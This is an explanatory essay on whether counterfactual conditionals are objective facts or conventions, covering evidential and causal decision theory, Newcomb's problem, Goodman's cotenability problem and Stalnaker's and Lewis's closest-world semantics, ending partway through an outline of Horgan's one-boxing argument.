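# Counterfactual conditionals in decision theory: objective facts or conventions of reasoning

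## What the dispute is about

A counterfactual conditional, or counterfactual, is a sentence of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". Philosophers write it A □→ C, and call A the antecedent and C the consequent. Examples are "if she had struck the match, it would have lit" and "if I were to take the train, I would arrive by noon". Historians, engineers and juries rely on such sentences, and philosophers have used them to analyse causation, knowledge, ability and much else. Despite the name, A need not be false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) points out. A doctor may argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had taken it, he would have just the symptoms he has now.

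Indicative conditionals, by contrast, concern what is in fact the case. The usual illustration, from the philosopher Ernest Adams, is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy in 1963, one indicative and one counterfactual.

Anyone who knows that somebody killed Kennedy should accept the indicative "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did," whatever they think of Oswald. But if Oswald acted alone, the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false, because nobody was ready to do it in his place. A person judging the indicative keeps her belief that someone killed Kennedy and asks who else it could have been, whereas to judge the counterfactual she gives up that belief and asks how the day would have gone if Oswald hadn't killed him.

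The dispute is about what, if anything, makes a counterfactual such as "If Oswald had not killed Kennedy, someone else would have" true or false. Nobody can rerun 1963 without Oswald to check. Realists hold that once speakers have settled what the sentence means, its truth value depends on laws, causes, chances or other facts about the world, and not on how anybody reasons. Conventionalists hold that the truth of such sentences, or the choice among their possible readings, rests on shared practices that could have been different. Nonfactualists deny that these sentences state facts, and hold that a person who asserts one expresses a way of supposing or reasoning. Later events depend on our acts and earlier ones do not, and perspectivalists hold that this direction comes from the standpoint of someone who is deliberating.

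The question is most pressing in decision theory. Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978) starts from the idea that a person weighing a major decision should ask, for each act she considers, what would happen if she performed it. She will perform at most one of these acts, so the antecedents of the other conditionals will remain false, and no later observation can check those conditionals directly.

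### Evidential and causal decision theory

Decision theorists usually compare acts by expected utility. For each possible outcome of an act, the agent multiplies its utility (a number for how much she values it) by its probability, then adds up the products. The probability has to take account of the act. Studying, for example, makes a student more likely to pass. She overlooks this if she reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and that she should therefore go out. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student is 90% confident that she will pass if she studies and 20% confident that she will pass if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her without fun and 5 with it, while failing is worth −8 without fun and −2 with it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−8) = 0.1, and going out has 0.2·5 + 0.8·(−2) = −0.6, so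 she should study.

The phrase "the probability that she will pass if she studies" is ambiguous. Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes it to be an ordinary conditional probability, P(C | A), which is the probability of A and C together divided by the probability of A. EDT ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them, while causal decision theory (CDT) ranks them by what they would bring about. The two theories agree about the student because studying is evidence that she will pass only to the extent that it helps her pass. But an event can be evidence of another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, heads on one toss of a coin of unknown bias is evidence of heads on the next toss but doesn't influence it.

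Acts can be signs in this way too. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. In the textbook's toy model, the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10. The agent's credence that she will get cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she abstains. Smoking therefore has an evidential expected utility of −7 and abstaining one of −2, so she should abstain according to EDT. She should smoke according to CDT, because abstaining cannot alter her genes and smoking leaves her better off by 1 whichever genes she has. Defenders of EDT reply that if the gene works through a desire, an agent who notices the desire already has the evidence, and she gains no more by acting on it. Her two conditional probabilities then become equal, and EDT also permits smoking. This reply, known as the tickle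 defence, is a good reason not to rest the case for CDT on medical examples alone.

In 1972 Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of conditionals was then a few years old, proposed in a letter to David Lewis that expected utility should use the probability of a conditional in place of a conditional probability. Gibbard and Harper developed the proposal. In the notation used here, the utility of an act A is

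U(A) = Σ P(A □→ C) · u(C)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes C, u(C) is the utility of an outcome, and P(A □→ C) is the agent's credence that C would come about if she did A. The evidential formula is the same except that P(C | A) stands in place of P(A □→ C).

The two formulas correspond to two ways of supposing something. For example, someone who supposes indicatively that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944 keeps her knowledge that Hitler never used such weapons, and concludes that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him. Someone who supposes it counterfactually thinks he would probably have used them. EDT evaluates an act by supposing indicatively that it is performed, while CDT supposes this counterfactually.

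### Newcomb's problem

In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle that he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would take only that box. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time. The 99% figure comes from Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* (2013).

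| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

What she would get if she took only the opaque box depends on how one reads the question, and a simpler case shows the ambiguity. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2021) describes two people talking on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that if the other were to jump, he would die. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he were to jump, there would be a net and he would live. Neither seems to have said anything false. The first speaker uses the standard reading of a counterfactual, which holds the past fixed almost up to the time of the antecedent, so the net is still missing when the man jumps. The second uses the backtracking reading, which lets the past differ to fit the antecedent, so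 there is a net because a man who wants to live would jump only if there were one.

We can apply the formula to the boxes by counting each dollar as one unit of utility. On the standard reading, the predictor's forecast is in the past and stays the same whether we suppose that the agent takes one box or both. If p is her credence that the million is there, then p is also her credence that she would get the million if she took one box, and her credence that she would get $1,001,000 if she took both.

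U(one box) = p·1,000,000 + (1 − p)·0 = p·1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p·1,001,000 + (1 − p)·1,000 = p·1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both comes out ahead by $1,000 for every value of p. The predictor's accuracy appears nowhere in the comparison.

On the backtracking reading, the agent reasons that if she took one box, the predictor would very probably have foreseen it. If her credences match the predictor's record, she has credence 0.99 that the million would be there if she took one box and 0.01 that it would be there if she took both.

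U(one box) = 0.99·1,000,000 + 0.01·0 = 990,000

U(both boxes) = 0.01·1,001,000 + 0.99·1,000 = 11,000

So the same formula, with the same payoffs, now favours taking one box by a wide margin. EDT gives exactly the same figures, since its conditional probabilities are also 0.99 and 0.01. An agent who decides by counterfactuals has not chosen between the two theories until she says which counterfactuals she means.

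Dorst argues that the story itself, not just a wish to make trouble for CDT, leads readers to the second reading of the conditional. He thinks that to be 99% sure of the predictor, the agent must believe it is right in nearly all the possible situations close to her own. The closest situation in which she takes one box is then one in which it predicted that she would. With a perfectly reliable predictor and utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four payoffs, he calculates a utility of 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both. He admits that his case for this understanding of reliability rests mostly on intuition. A two-boxer can also accept the predictor's record but dispute which situation is closest, since one in which only the choice differs might count as closer to the agent's own than one in which the forecast differs too.

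There is some disagreement about whether the advice must depend on how the conditionals are read. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) reports the common view that it must, which John Martin Fischer rejects. Fischer holds that a two-boxer can accept the backtracking conditionals and still argue that taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box holds. Carlson thinks this argument fails. For anyone who ranks acts by the formula above, the advice does depend on the reading, as a matter of arithmetic.

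### Senses of "objective"

If the advice depends on how we read the counterfactual, we can ask whether there is an objective fact about what would happen if the agent took one box. People who say there is may be making different claims.

People who call counterfactuals objective may mean that a conditional's truth value does not depend on the speaker's interests once its meaning is settled. This claim is modest, and it is hard to deny in Newcomb's problem. On the standard reading, whether "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,001,000" is true depends on what is in the opaque box, not on what the agent hopes. Any uncertainty she has about what she would get is uncertainty about how much is in the box, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* says of a similar case. But the backtracking reading can also be objective in this sense, because it makes the sentence's truth depend on how the predictor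 works and what information it had, which are also facts.

A stronger claim is that one meaning is the right one for making choices, so that an agent who deliberates with the other makes a mistake. Facts about the box and the predictor do not obviously establish this, since both parties can agree on all of them. Ordinary usage does not obviously establish it either, since someone can believe that one meaning is right for decisions without believing that English conditionals have it. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow contrasts Lewis, who used English counterfactuals on their standard reading, with Brian Skyrms, another founder of CDT. Skyrms thought the English conditional was too ambiguous, so he stipulated that his own holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice causally influences, even where English does not work that way.

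Or people may mean that every such conditional has a determinate truth value, so that for each act open to the agent, there is a particular outcome that would result. Gallow calls this assumption counterfactual determinacy and shows how the formula above fails without it. Suppose the agent can pay $100 for a bet that returns $1 if a coin lands heads. She would lose $99 on heads and $100 on tails. Suppose also that nothing settles how the coin would land, and that "if she bought the bet, she would lose $99" and "if she bought the bet, she would lose $100" are therefore both false in every possible situation. Her credence in each is then zero, so the formula gives the purchase a utility of zero and ranks it as equal to declining, although she would be certain to lose at least $99. Adding that she would lose one sum or the other does not solve the problem, because on some theories of meaning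 that disjunction is true although neither half of it is.

Lewis rejected determinacy for outcomes but kept it for chances. He could say that if the agent bought the bet, the chance of heads would be one half, without saying how the coin would land. His paper *Causal decision theory* (1981) weighs acts using dependency hypotheses, which are maximally specific propositions about how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts. She works out the expected value of an act under each hypothesis and averages the results, weighted by her credence in each hypothesis. If she is sure that the coin is fair, buying the bet has an expected value of 0.5·(−99) + 0.5·(−100) = −99.5, and she declines. Howard Sobel and James Joyce assume less than Lewis and allow that even the chances could be indeterminate. Other philosophers assume more and posit primitive facts about how the coin would have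 landed, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such "counterfacts" remain controversial.

### Senses of "convention"

In its least contentious sense, "convention" concerns the meaning of words. English speakers could have used "if she were to" only for backtracking, and Skyrms could have stipulated a different meaning. Either choice would change which fact a sentence states without changing the facts, just as redefining the foot would change a mountain's measurement in feet without changing its height. A realist about counterfactuals can accept convention in this sense.

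Stipulations in the description of a problem are different, because their wording and people's habits of reading puzzles help determine what would happen in the imagined case. The blog post *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention* compares "the first box always contains $1000" with "the first box contains $1000". The word "always" suggests that the statement covers the choices the agent does not make as well as the one she does. Without it, a reader may take the statement to cover only what actually happens. Similarly, if the puzzle describes the predictor as perfect, readers assume that it would have been right whatever the agent chose. If instead a trustworthy source has told the agent that the forecast will be correct, readers may feel free to imagine that another choice would have proved it wrong. The post also raises the objection that what counts as a good decision surely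 isn't a matter of social convention alone.

A rule of supposition that people adopt because it is useful is a convention in yet another sense. For example, people might imagine the world as it was up to the time of the act, make the smallest change that allows the act, and then use the laws of nature to work out what follows. A realist regards this as a method for finding out what would happen. A nonfactualist may regard it as a procedure that people follow because it helps them plan, with no further fact for it to get right. A procedure is neither true nor false, but it can be good or bad, and agreement does not make it good, since a whole community could adopt a way of supposing that repeatedly led its members to poor decisions.

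Dependence on a standpoint is different from dependence on convention. Which trees are to the left of a path depends on the direction a person is walking, and walkers could not change this by agreement. Perspectivalists say something similar about the past in deliberation. An agent deciding what to do treats her own act as open and what came before it as given, and the direction of dependence reflects that position. If they are right, anyone who deliberates will find this asymmetry, so it is not an arbitrary custom, but a description of the world from no particular standpoint would leave it out. A philosopher can therefore reject realism without taking counterfactuals to be conventional.

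A person can also accept objectivity in one sense and reject it in another, as *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper in defence of taking one box, shows. The paper casts doubt on whether English counterfactuals always exclude backtracking. Someone known to insist on eight hours of sleep can truly say that if he had got up at six rather than eight, he would have gone to bed at ten rather than midnight. But the paper accepts Gibbard and Harper's stipulation that their conditionals exclude backtracking, and grants that, on this convention, an agent who takes one box would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. It denies that this truth can justify taking both, because an aim that can be stated only by comparison with what one would otherwise have got does not, on its own, justify an act. Lewis, who took both boxes, agreed about what she would have got, but held that counterfactuals of just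 this kind should persuade the agent to take both.

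## How context selects the worlds a counterfactual is about

Supposing something false requires keeping some facts and giving up others. In Newcomb's problem, the standard reading keeps the predictor's forecast, while the backtracking reading gives it up. In 1947 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to state a rule for deciding which facts to keep in a counterfactual.

### Goodman's problem

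"If I had struck this match, it would have lit" seems true of a dry match that nobody ever strikes, but striking alone does not guarantee a flame. There must also be oxygen, the match must be dry and well made, and the wind must be light. Goodman therefore proposed that A □→ C is true when A, together with certain true background statements and laws, entails C. He then had to say which truths may serve as background.

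*Counterfactual Conditionals* (Dohrn 2020) retraces Goodman's successive attempts to say which truths belong in the background. The background cannot include every truth, because one truth is that I did not strike the match, which contradicts the supposition that I did, and a contradiction entails everything. Requiring only that the background be consistent with the antecedent is not enough either. If Jones is in neither of the Carolinas, we can ask where he would have been if he had been in one of them. We can conclude that he would have been in North Carolina by keeping the fact that he is not in South Carolina, or that he would have been in South Carolina by keeping the fact that he is not in North Carolina.

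Goodman next considered a further requirement, that no other set of truths should lead from the same supposition to the opposite conclusion. The match example is a problem for this requirement too. The match did not in fact light, and someone who keeps this truth, along with the oxygen and everything else except the dryness, can derive that if I had struck the match, it would not have been dry. We want to keep the dryness and give up the fact that the match did not light, but nothing in logic distinguishes the two.

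Goodman could see only one remedy, which was to admit a truth P only if it is "cotenable" with A, meaning that P would not have been false if A had been true:

P is cotenable with A if and only if ¬(A □→ ¬P)

The match's dryness is cotenable with striking it, since striking would not have made it wet, but its staying unlit is not, since it would have lit if struck. To decide whether striking would have lit the match, then, we must know whether its staying unlit is cotenable with striking, which itself depends on whether striking would have lit it. Goodman admitted that he saw no way out of this circle. A realist who thinks that ordinary facts make counterfactuals true needs another way to say which of those facts to keep.

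### Truth in the closest worlds

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) began with how people decide whether to believe a conditional. Following a suggestion by Frank Ramsey, he proposed that they hypothetically add the antecedent to their beliefs, adjust the other beliefs as far as consistency requires, and see whether they then accept the consequent. To get from belief to truth, he replaced the set of beliefs with a possible world, a complete way things might have been. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in a world where the antecedent holds and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world.

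Formally, a selection function f takes an antecedent A and a world w and returns a world f(A, w).

A □→ C is true at w if and only if C is true at f(A, w)

Stalnaker placed four conditions on the function:

- A is true at f(A, w).
- If A is impossible, and only then, f returns an "absurd world" in which everything is true.
- If A is already true at w, then f(A, w) is w itself.
- If A is true at f(B, w) and B is true at f(A, w), then f(A, w) and f(B, w) are the same world.

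The last two ensure that all the selections made from w fit a single ranking of worlds by closeness, with w at the top.

Dohrn doubts that Ramsey's procedure leads to this truth condition. A person revising her beliefs can keep only what she believes, but the closest world shares many facts with ours that nobody knows. This difference matters for realism because those unknown facts can make a speaker wrong about a counterfactual even if she revised her beliefs without mistakes.

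David Lewis used the ranking directly and allowed ties. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he counts A □→ C as true at w if some world where A and C are both true is closer to w than any world where A is true and C is false. The conditional also counts as true by default if A is true in no world under consideration.

| World | Do I strike the match? | Is it dry? | Does it light? |
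|---|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | No | Yes | No |
| x | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| y | Yes | No | No |

Suppose x is closer to w than y is. The closest world where I strike the match is x, so "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true. The closest world where I strike a wet match is y, so "if I had struck the match and it had been wet, it would have lit" is false. The model therefore allows a true counterfactual to become false when a clause is added to its antecedent, a feature of counterfactuals that had puzzled Goodman.

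Suppose instead that y is closer than x. Then "if I had struck the match, it would not have been dry" is true, which is the result Goodman wanted to avoid. But this ranking meets every formal condition that the first one does. Which facts to keep now depends on which world is closer, and the truth conditions do not explain why x is closer than y.

Stalnaker thought that the formal properties of the conditional, even together with all the facts, might not determine whether a counterfactual is true. He called the choice of a ranking of worlds a "pragmatic problem", meaning a problem about how sentences are used in context. He compared conditionals with sentences containing "all" or "everyone". The word "everyone" has one meaning, but a speaker who says that everyone has arrived may be talking about a family or a committee, and listeners usually know which without being told.

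Even the formal conditions are in dispute. In another of Quine's examples, the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi are imagined as compatriots. Would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Lewis allowed the two kinds of world to rank equally, which makes both conditionals false. Stalnaker allowed no ties, but held that the ranking is vague here and that each acceptable way of making it precise makes one of the two conditionals true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* supports Stalnaker's view with an argument about a fair coin that nobody flips. Most people assign 50% probability to "if someone flipped it, it would land heads" and 50% to the same sentence with "tails". The two cannot both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true must be 100%, which is hard to explain if both are false. The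 expected utility formula that uses P(A □→ C) requires the probabilities to add up in this way, and it gave the wrong result for the $100 bet on a coin because they did not.

Lewis and Stalnaker also disagreed about whether there is always a closest world. Lewis imagined a line an inch long and asked how long it would be if it were longer than an inch. For every world where it is longer by some amount, there is a closer one where it is longer by half as much, so no world is closest. But then it seems to follow, for any length above an inch, that the line would be shorter than that, and no length above an inch satisfies all these conditionals. Stalnaker answered that in most contexts such tiny differences do not count towards similarity. If so, context determines how finely to rank the worlds as well as what to rank them by.

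### Caesar in Korea

Another pair of Quine's examples shows how much the ranking can vary:

- If Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb.
- If Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used catapults.

In a conversation about Caesar's ruthlessness, it sounds right to say that he would have used the atom bomb if he had been in command in Korea, because we keep his character and bring his knowledge up to the 1950s. If the conversation is about the weapons he knew, we leave his knowledge as it was, and it sounds right to say that he would have used catapults. Lewis thought it right to assert either sentence, though not both together, because each is true on a way of resolving the vagueness that suits some contexts. Two historians who assert one sentence each need not disagree about Caesar or about Korea. But the facts still constrain what each may say.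 If Caesar had been a timid commander who shrank from killing, "he would have used the atom bomb" would be false even on the reading that gives him modern knowledge.

Lewis explained backtracking in the same way, using an example from P. B. Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. It seems that if Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel. In that case Jack, who is normally generous, would help.

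Lewis accepted both conclusions, each under its own resolution of the vagueness, but noticed that people treat the two differently. They usually mark backtracking with a clumsier phrase such as "there would have to have been". When a speaker argues this way, cooperative listeners switch to a reading on which he could be right, then switch back. Asked a moment later whether Jim loses anything by his pride, they will say he doesn't, since Jack would have refused anyway. This answer assumes that the quarrel still happened. Lewis called the reading that holds the past fixed "standard" because people return to it unless the conversation gives them a reason to use another.

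### Nixon and the button

The remaining task was to find a ranking of worlds that yields the standard reading. One could stipulate that the closest worlds are those given by the rule mentioned earlier, of keeping the past, making the smallest change and then applying the laws of nature. The change would have to begin shortly before the time of the antecedent, because otherwise a match that lay a foot from the box until the moment of striking would have to cross that foot in no time. Lewis thought this rule worked well in most everyday cases, but he rejected it as a general analysis. It cannot handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which is not about a particular time. It also excludes by definition any case in which the past depends on the present, and he did not think a theory of conditionals should declare time travel impossible.

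In 1973, David Lewis ranked worlds by overall similarity, in the familiar, intuitive sense. Kit Fine objected with an example. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch a nuclear attack, and he never pressed it. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may well be true. But a world where he presses it and a fault stops the signal is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so ranking worlds by intuitive similarity makes the conditional false.

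Lewis replied that the similarity relation behind counterfactuals need not be the one behind our offhand judgments of similarity. He proposed working out what it is from counterfactuals we already know to be true or false. He imagined a world w₀ in which Nixon never presses the button, the launch system works faultlessly and nobody can stop an attack once it begins. The laws of w₀ are deterministic, meaning that any two worlds that obey them perfectly are exactly alike either always or never. He then compared four kinds of world in which Nixon presses the button at a time t. A "miracle" in one of these worlds is an event that violates the laws of w₀, but not the laws of the world where it happens.

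| World | When it matches w₀ perfectly | Miracles | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Until shortly before t | One small | The missiles launch |
| w₂ | Never | None | Nixon presses the button as a lawful result of a different past |
| w₃ | Until shortly before t | Two small | The signal vanishes, but traces of the act remain |
| w₄ | Until shortly before t, and again from soon after t | One small, one very large | The signal and every trace vanish |

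In w₁, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, he presses the button, and everything afterwards follows the laws. The conditional seems to be about this world, so Lewis asked how the worlds must be ranked for w₁ to be closer than each of the others.

Nothing in w₂ violates the laws, but since w₂ differs from w₀ at one time, it differs at every time, and the differences may be large even in the remote past. If w₂ were the closest world, there would be no limit to backtracking. Counterfactuals would also be useless, as Jonathan Bennett pointed out, because we know too little to work out what such a past would have been like. A long stretch of perfect match must therefore count for more than avoiding a small miracle, though a miracle raises difficulties for an agent who believes that her choice is determined.

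In w₃, a second small miracle stops the signal on its way to the rockets. The world stays much like w₀ for a while, but Nixon's fingerprint is on the button, a tape has recorded the click, and the wire is slightly warm. Since w₁ must count as closer to w₀ than w₃ does, close but imperfect resemblance cannot outweigh even one small miracle.

In w₄ the resemblance is perfect from soon after t. This requires changes to the fingerprint, the recording, Nixon's memories and the light that has already left the window, each involving a different kind of violation of law. Even a perfect match for the whole of the future must not outweigh a miracle that large.

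Lewis drew these comparisons together in four priorities:

1. Above all, avoid big, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Next, maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match perfectly.
3. Then avoid even small, local and simple violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts, even in matters that concern us greatly.

We rank the four worlds by taking the priorities in order. Only w₄ contains a big miracle, so it comes last. Of the rest, w₂ is the least close because it has no region of perfect match with w₀. The perfect match ends at the same time in w₁ and w₃, so we compare them on the third priority, and w₁ is closer because it has one small miracle instead of two. The missiles launch in w₁, so Fine's conditional is true. Fine's objection works only if approximate similarity outweighs a small miracle.

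None of the four priorities refers to earlier or later times. Lewis argued that they hold the past fixed because, if w₀ is a world like ours, a small miracle is enough to make another world diverge from it, but only an enormous one could make the two converge perfectly again. In a world containing a single atom, convergence would be as easy as divergence, so he concluded that the past there would not be fixed in this sense. Adam Elga later challenged the claim about convergence with an argument from statistical mechanics. If Lewis was right, though, speakers' practice explains why we use these priorities, and physical facts explain why they hold the past fixed.

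### Objections to the ranking

Sidney Morgenbesser supplied a case that Lewis's priorities handle badly. Someone offers you a bet on heads and you decline. The coin is then tossed and lands heads. "If you had bet on heads, you would have won" sounds true. If the toss is a matter of chance, there are worlds where you bet and the coin lands heads, and others where you bet and it lands tails. Worlds of both kinds can match ours perfectly until just before your decision, and neither kind needs more miracles. Neither matches perfectly afterwards, since your bet leaves traces on everything nearby. Only approximate similarity favours heads, so it must have some weight if the conditional is to be true. But Pavel Tichý and Frank Jackson gave cases that Lewis's analysis seems to handle correctly only if approximate similarity has no weight. Lewis reported both kinds of case and said he would like to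 know why they differ.

A natural explanation is that we keep the result of the toss because betting would not have influenced it. Skyrms's stipulated conditional also keeps the result, because it holds fixed whatever the choice does not causally influence. Lewis could not add causal independence to his priorities without circularity, because he wanted to analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals.

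G. Lee Bowie made a broader charge of circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that any weights that predict our judgments would have to be too complex to justify independently of those judgments. Lewis did derive his priorities from such judgments, and he said so. He replied that the method still yields something testable, since priorities derived from the example of Nixon's button must also work for other examples. This seems to me a fair defence of a theory of meaning, because fitting a hypothesis to some data and testing it on more is ordinary practice. But it gives no reason to make the judgments that served as data. Lewis chose his priorities so that the past would stay fixed, so they will not persuade someone who doubts that it should.

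Paul Horwich asked why people should have evolved "such a baroque notion of counterfactual dependence". Lewis's comparison with w₂ provides part of an answer. On the standard reading, people can reason with whatever they know about the past, and they could hardly reason at all if every supposition changed the whole of history. This explains why it is useful to hold the past fixed, but not why people would use the four priorities, since the simpler rule that Lewis rejected would be just as useful in everyday life. Alan Hájek objects that scientists have no use for such a notion of similarity, and he ties counterfactuals to objective chance instead.

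Michael Morreau questioned whether different respects of similarity can be combined into an overall ranking. He drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that, given at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these is that no single voter always gets his way. In Morreau's argument, respects of similarity take the place of voters. A strict order of priorities like Lewis's avoids the contradiction by giving up the condition against a dictator, since the first priority settles the ranking whenever two worlds differ on it. This is less clearly objectionable than a dictator in an election, because a respect of similarity has no claim to fair treatment, but a defender still has to explain why avoiding big miracles should come first.

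Some philosophers have responded to these difficulties by giving up similarity. The linguist Angelika Kratzer complained that the similarity theory "just doesn't say enough" and returned to Goodman's idea of adding premises to the antecedent. On her account, context supplies some facts that must be kept and others that are kept as far as consistency allows. Lewis proved that her semantics is equivalent to one that ranks worlds but may leave some pairs uncompared. Her account makes it easier to state which facts a speaker is keeping, but it remains unclear how context supplies them.

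Stalnaker instead refused to reduce closeness to anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a theory of counterfactuals does not need an account of closeness that is free of counterfactual notions. Bowie's charge of circularity then has little force, since Stalnaker offers no reduction that could be circular. But two people who disagree about what would have happened cannot settle the matter by first agreeing on which worlds are closest, because their disagreement about closeness may just be the same disagreement.

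### What usage settles and what the world settles

For both Stalnaker and Lewis, usage and context select a ranking of worlds, and facts about the worlds settle whether a counterfactual is true on that ranking. In Stalnaker's example, a man wonders what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. He has picked out a world with the same history as ours up to yesterday and the same boss, with the same habits and temper. But he doesn't know how the boss reacts in that world, and he can gather evidence by asking her secretary what mood she was in. Stalnaker could therefore describe the conditional as providing "a set of conventions for selecting possible situations" and still hold that counterfactuals give us information about the world.

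On this view, a counterfactual is objectively true or false once its meaning is fixed, but the choice of meaning is conventional. The formal semantics does not require even this much realism, since a nonfactualist can use the same rankings and logic and treat a ranking as a description of how a person supposes things. The semantics also gives no reason to prefer one ranking over another for any particular purpose, although the choice can change what an agent does.

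Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem takes both boxes and the opaque one is empty. Consider two possible worlds in which she takes only the opaque box. In one it is empty, and in the other it contains the million because the predictor foresaw her choice. We can rank either world as closer to the actual one without breaking any of Stalnaker's four conditions. By Lewis's priorities, the world with the empty box is closer, because it matches the actual past for longer. But Lewis chose those priorities to fit conditionals on the standard reading, so someone who thinks the agent should decide by the backtracking reading can accept everything he showed about them.

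## Which reading of the conditional should guide a choice

The blog post *An argument against some causal decision theories* describes someone who wants to go for a walk, but only if it is not raining. It is raining heavily, and she follows Gibbard and Harper's advice to ask what would happen if she performed each act. On the backtracking reading, she can reason that she would go out only in dry weather, so if she went for a walk, it would be dry. By their formula, she should therefore go out, but she will get soaked if she does.

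On the standard reading, the rain is held fixed, so she stays in, which is plainly right. The example suggests that backtracking has no place in deliberation, however natural it may be in conversation. But in Newcomb's problem, agents who choose by the backtracking reading usually get the million, while those who choose by the standard reading usually get a thousand.

### Control over the outcome

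In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Harold Noonan draws out a consequence of Gibbard and Harper's stipulation that their conditionals do not backtrack. Before choosing, the agent considers "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and "if I were to take both, I would get just a thousand". If the forecast is correct, the conditional about the act she goes on to perform is true and the other is false. This holds even if the predictor is infallible in Gibbard and Harper's sense, which means only that its forecasts are in fact always correct, not that the forecast would have been different if she had chosen differently.

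Causalists justify this reading by appealing to control. Lewis complained that the older, non-causal theory amounts to "managing the news". Taking one box would be good news about what is in the opaque box, but it would not put the money there. Gallow states the idea as a rule that an agent should care only about features of the world she may be able to influence.

Lewis expresses this idea by averaging an act's value over dependency hypotheses:

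U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K)

P(K) is the agent's credence in a hypothesis K about how what she cares about depends on her acts, and V(A and K) is the value she expects if she does A and the hypothesis is true. EDT's value for the same act can be written with the same hypotheses:

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) · V(A and K)

The formulas differ only in their weights. In Newcomb's problem, each hypothesis K specifies whether the million is in the opaque box. The agent's credence that it is there is higher conditional on her taking only that box, so P(K | A) differs from P(K). Lewis uses P(K) as the weight because the agent has no influence over which hypothesis is true.

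If each act would have a determinate outcome, Lewis's formula agrees with Gibbard and Harper's. Each hypothesis then specifies one outcome for each act. Suppose exactly two hypotheses, K₁ and K₂, include the conditional "if the agent did A, O would result", and O settles everything she cares about. Her credence in the conditional is then P(K₁) + P(K₂), and V(A and K₁) and V(A and K₂) both equal the utility of O. Grouping the terms of Lewis's sum by outcome therefore gives Gibbard and Harper's sum of P(A □→ O) · u(O) over all outcomes.

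Lewis regarded dependency hypotheses as objective in the sense that neither the agent's opinions nor her choice makes them true. In one of his examples, Lewis may be able to make a cat called Bruce purr loudly or softly as he pleases, or Bruce may purr softly whatever Lewis does. Lewis may not know which is true, or may be wrong about it, and deciding what to do will not change how much influence he has. In a passage that Gallow quotes, Lewis wrote that the hypotheses "specify his influence over other things, but over them he has no influence". Where chance plays a part, a hypothesis gives the objective chances that each act would produce.

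He also suggested that counterfactuals about chances could capture every dependency hypothesis, but "much more tentatively" than he proposed the formula itself. Joyce later gave a reason for doubt. Suppose you were to have one more child than you ever actually have. Joyce thinks there is no answer to what her chance of becoming a dentist would be, because the actual facts do not make any figure reasonable.

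Even if every dependency hypothesis is as objective as Lewis hoped, that does not settle how to weight the hypotheses. An evidentialist can agree that exactly one is true and that the agent cannot influence which one, and still weight each by its probability conditional on the act, P(K | A). To rule this out, Lewis needs the further claim that evidence about what an agent cannot influence gives her no reason to act.

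### Knowledge that does not depend on the act

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, accepted Lewis's account of the vagueness of counterfactuals and used it to defend taking one box. A post on the blog thiagovscoelho explains the notion at the centre of his defence, which he called act-independent knowledge. An agent has such knowledge if it does not rest on any evidence about which act she will perform. With a perfect predictor, the argument can be set out as follows:

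1. Conditionals about what would happen if the agent took one box or both are vague, and they have a standard and a backtracking resolution.
2. On the standard resolution, she would get more by taking both, and on the backtracking resolution, she would get more by taking one.
3. Which resolution is appropriate depends on the purpose for which she uses the conditionals, and here her purpose is to choose.
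4. She has act-independent knowledge that her act will match the forecast.
5. In choosing, she may disregard possibilities that conflict with her act-independent knowledge.
6. On the backtracking resolution, she compares only possibilities in which her act matches the forecast. On the standard resolution, one of the two possibilities she compares is a mismatch.
7. She may therefore choose by the backtracking resolution and take one box.

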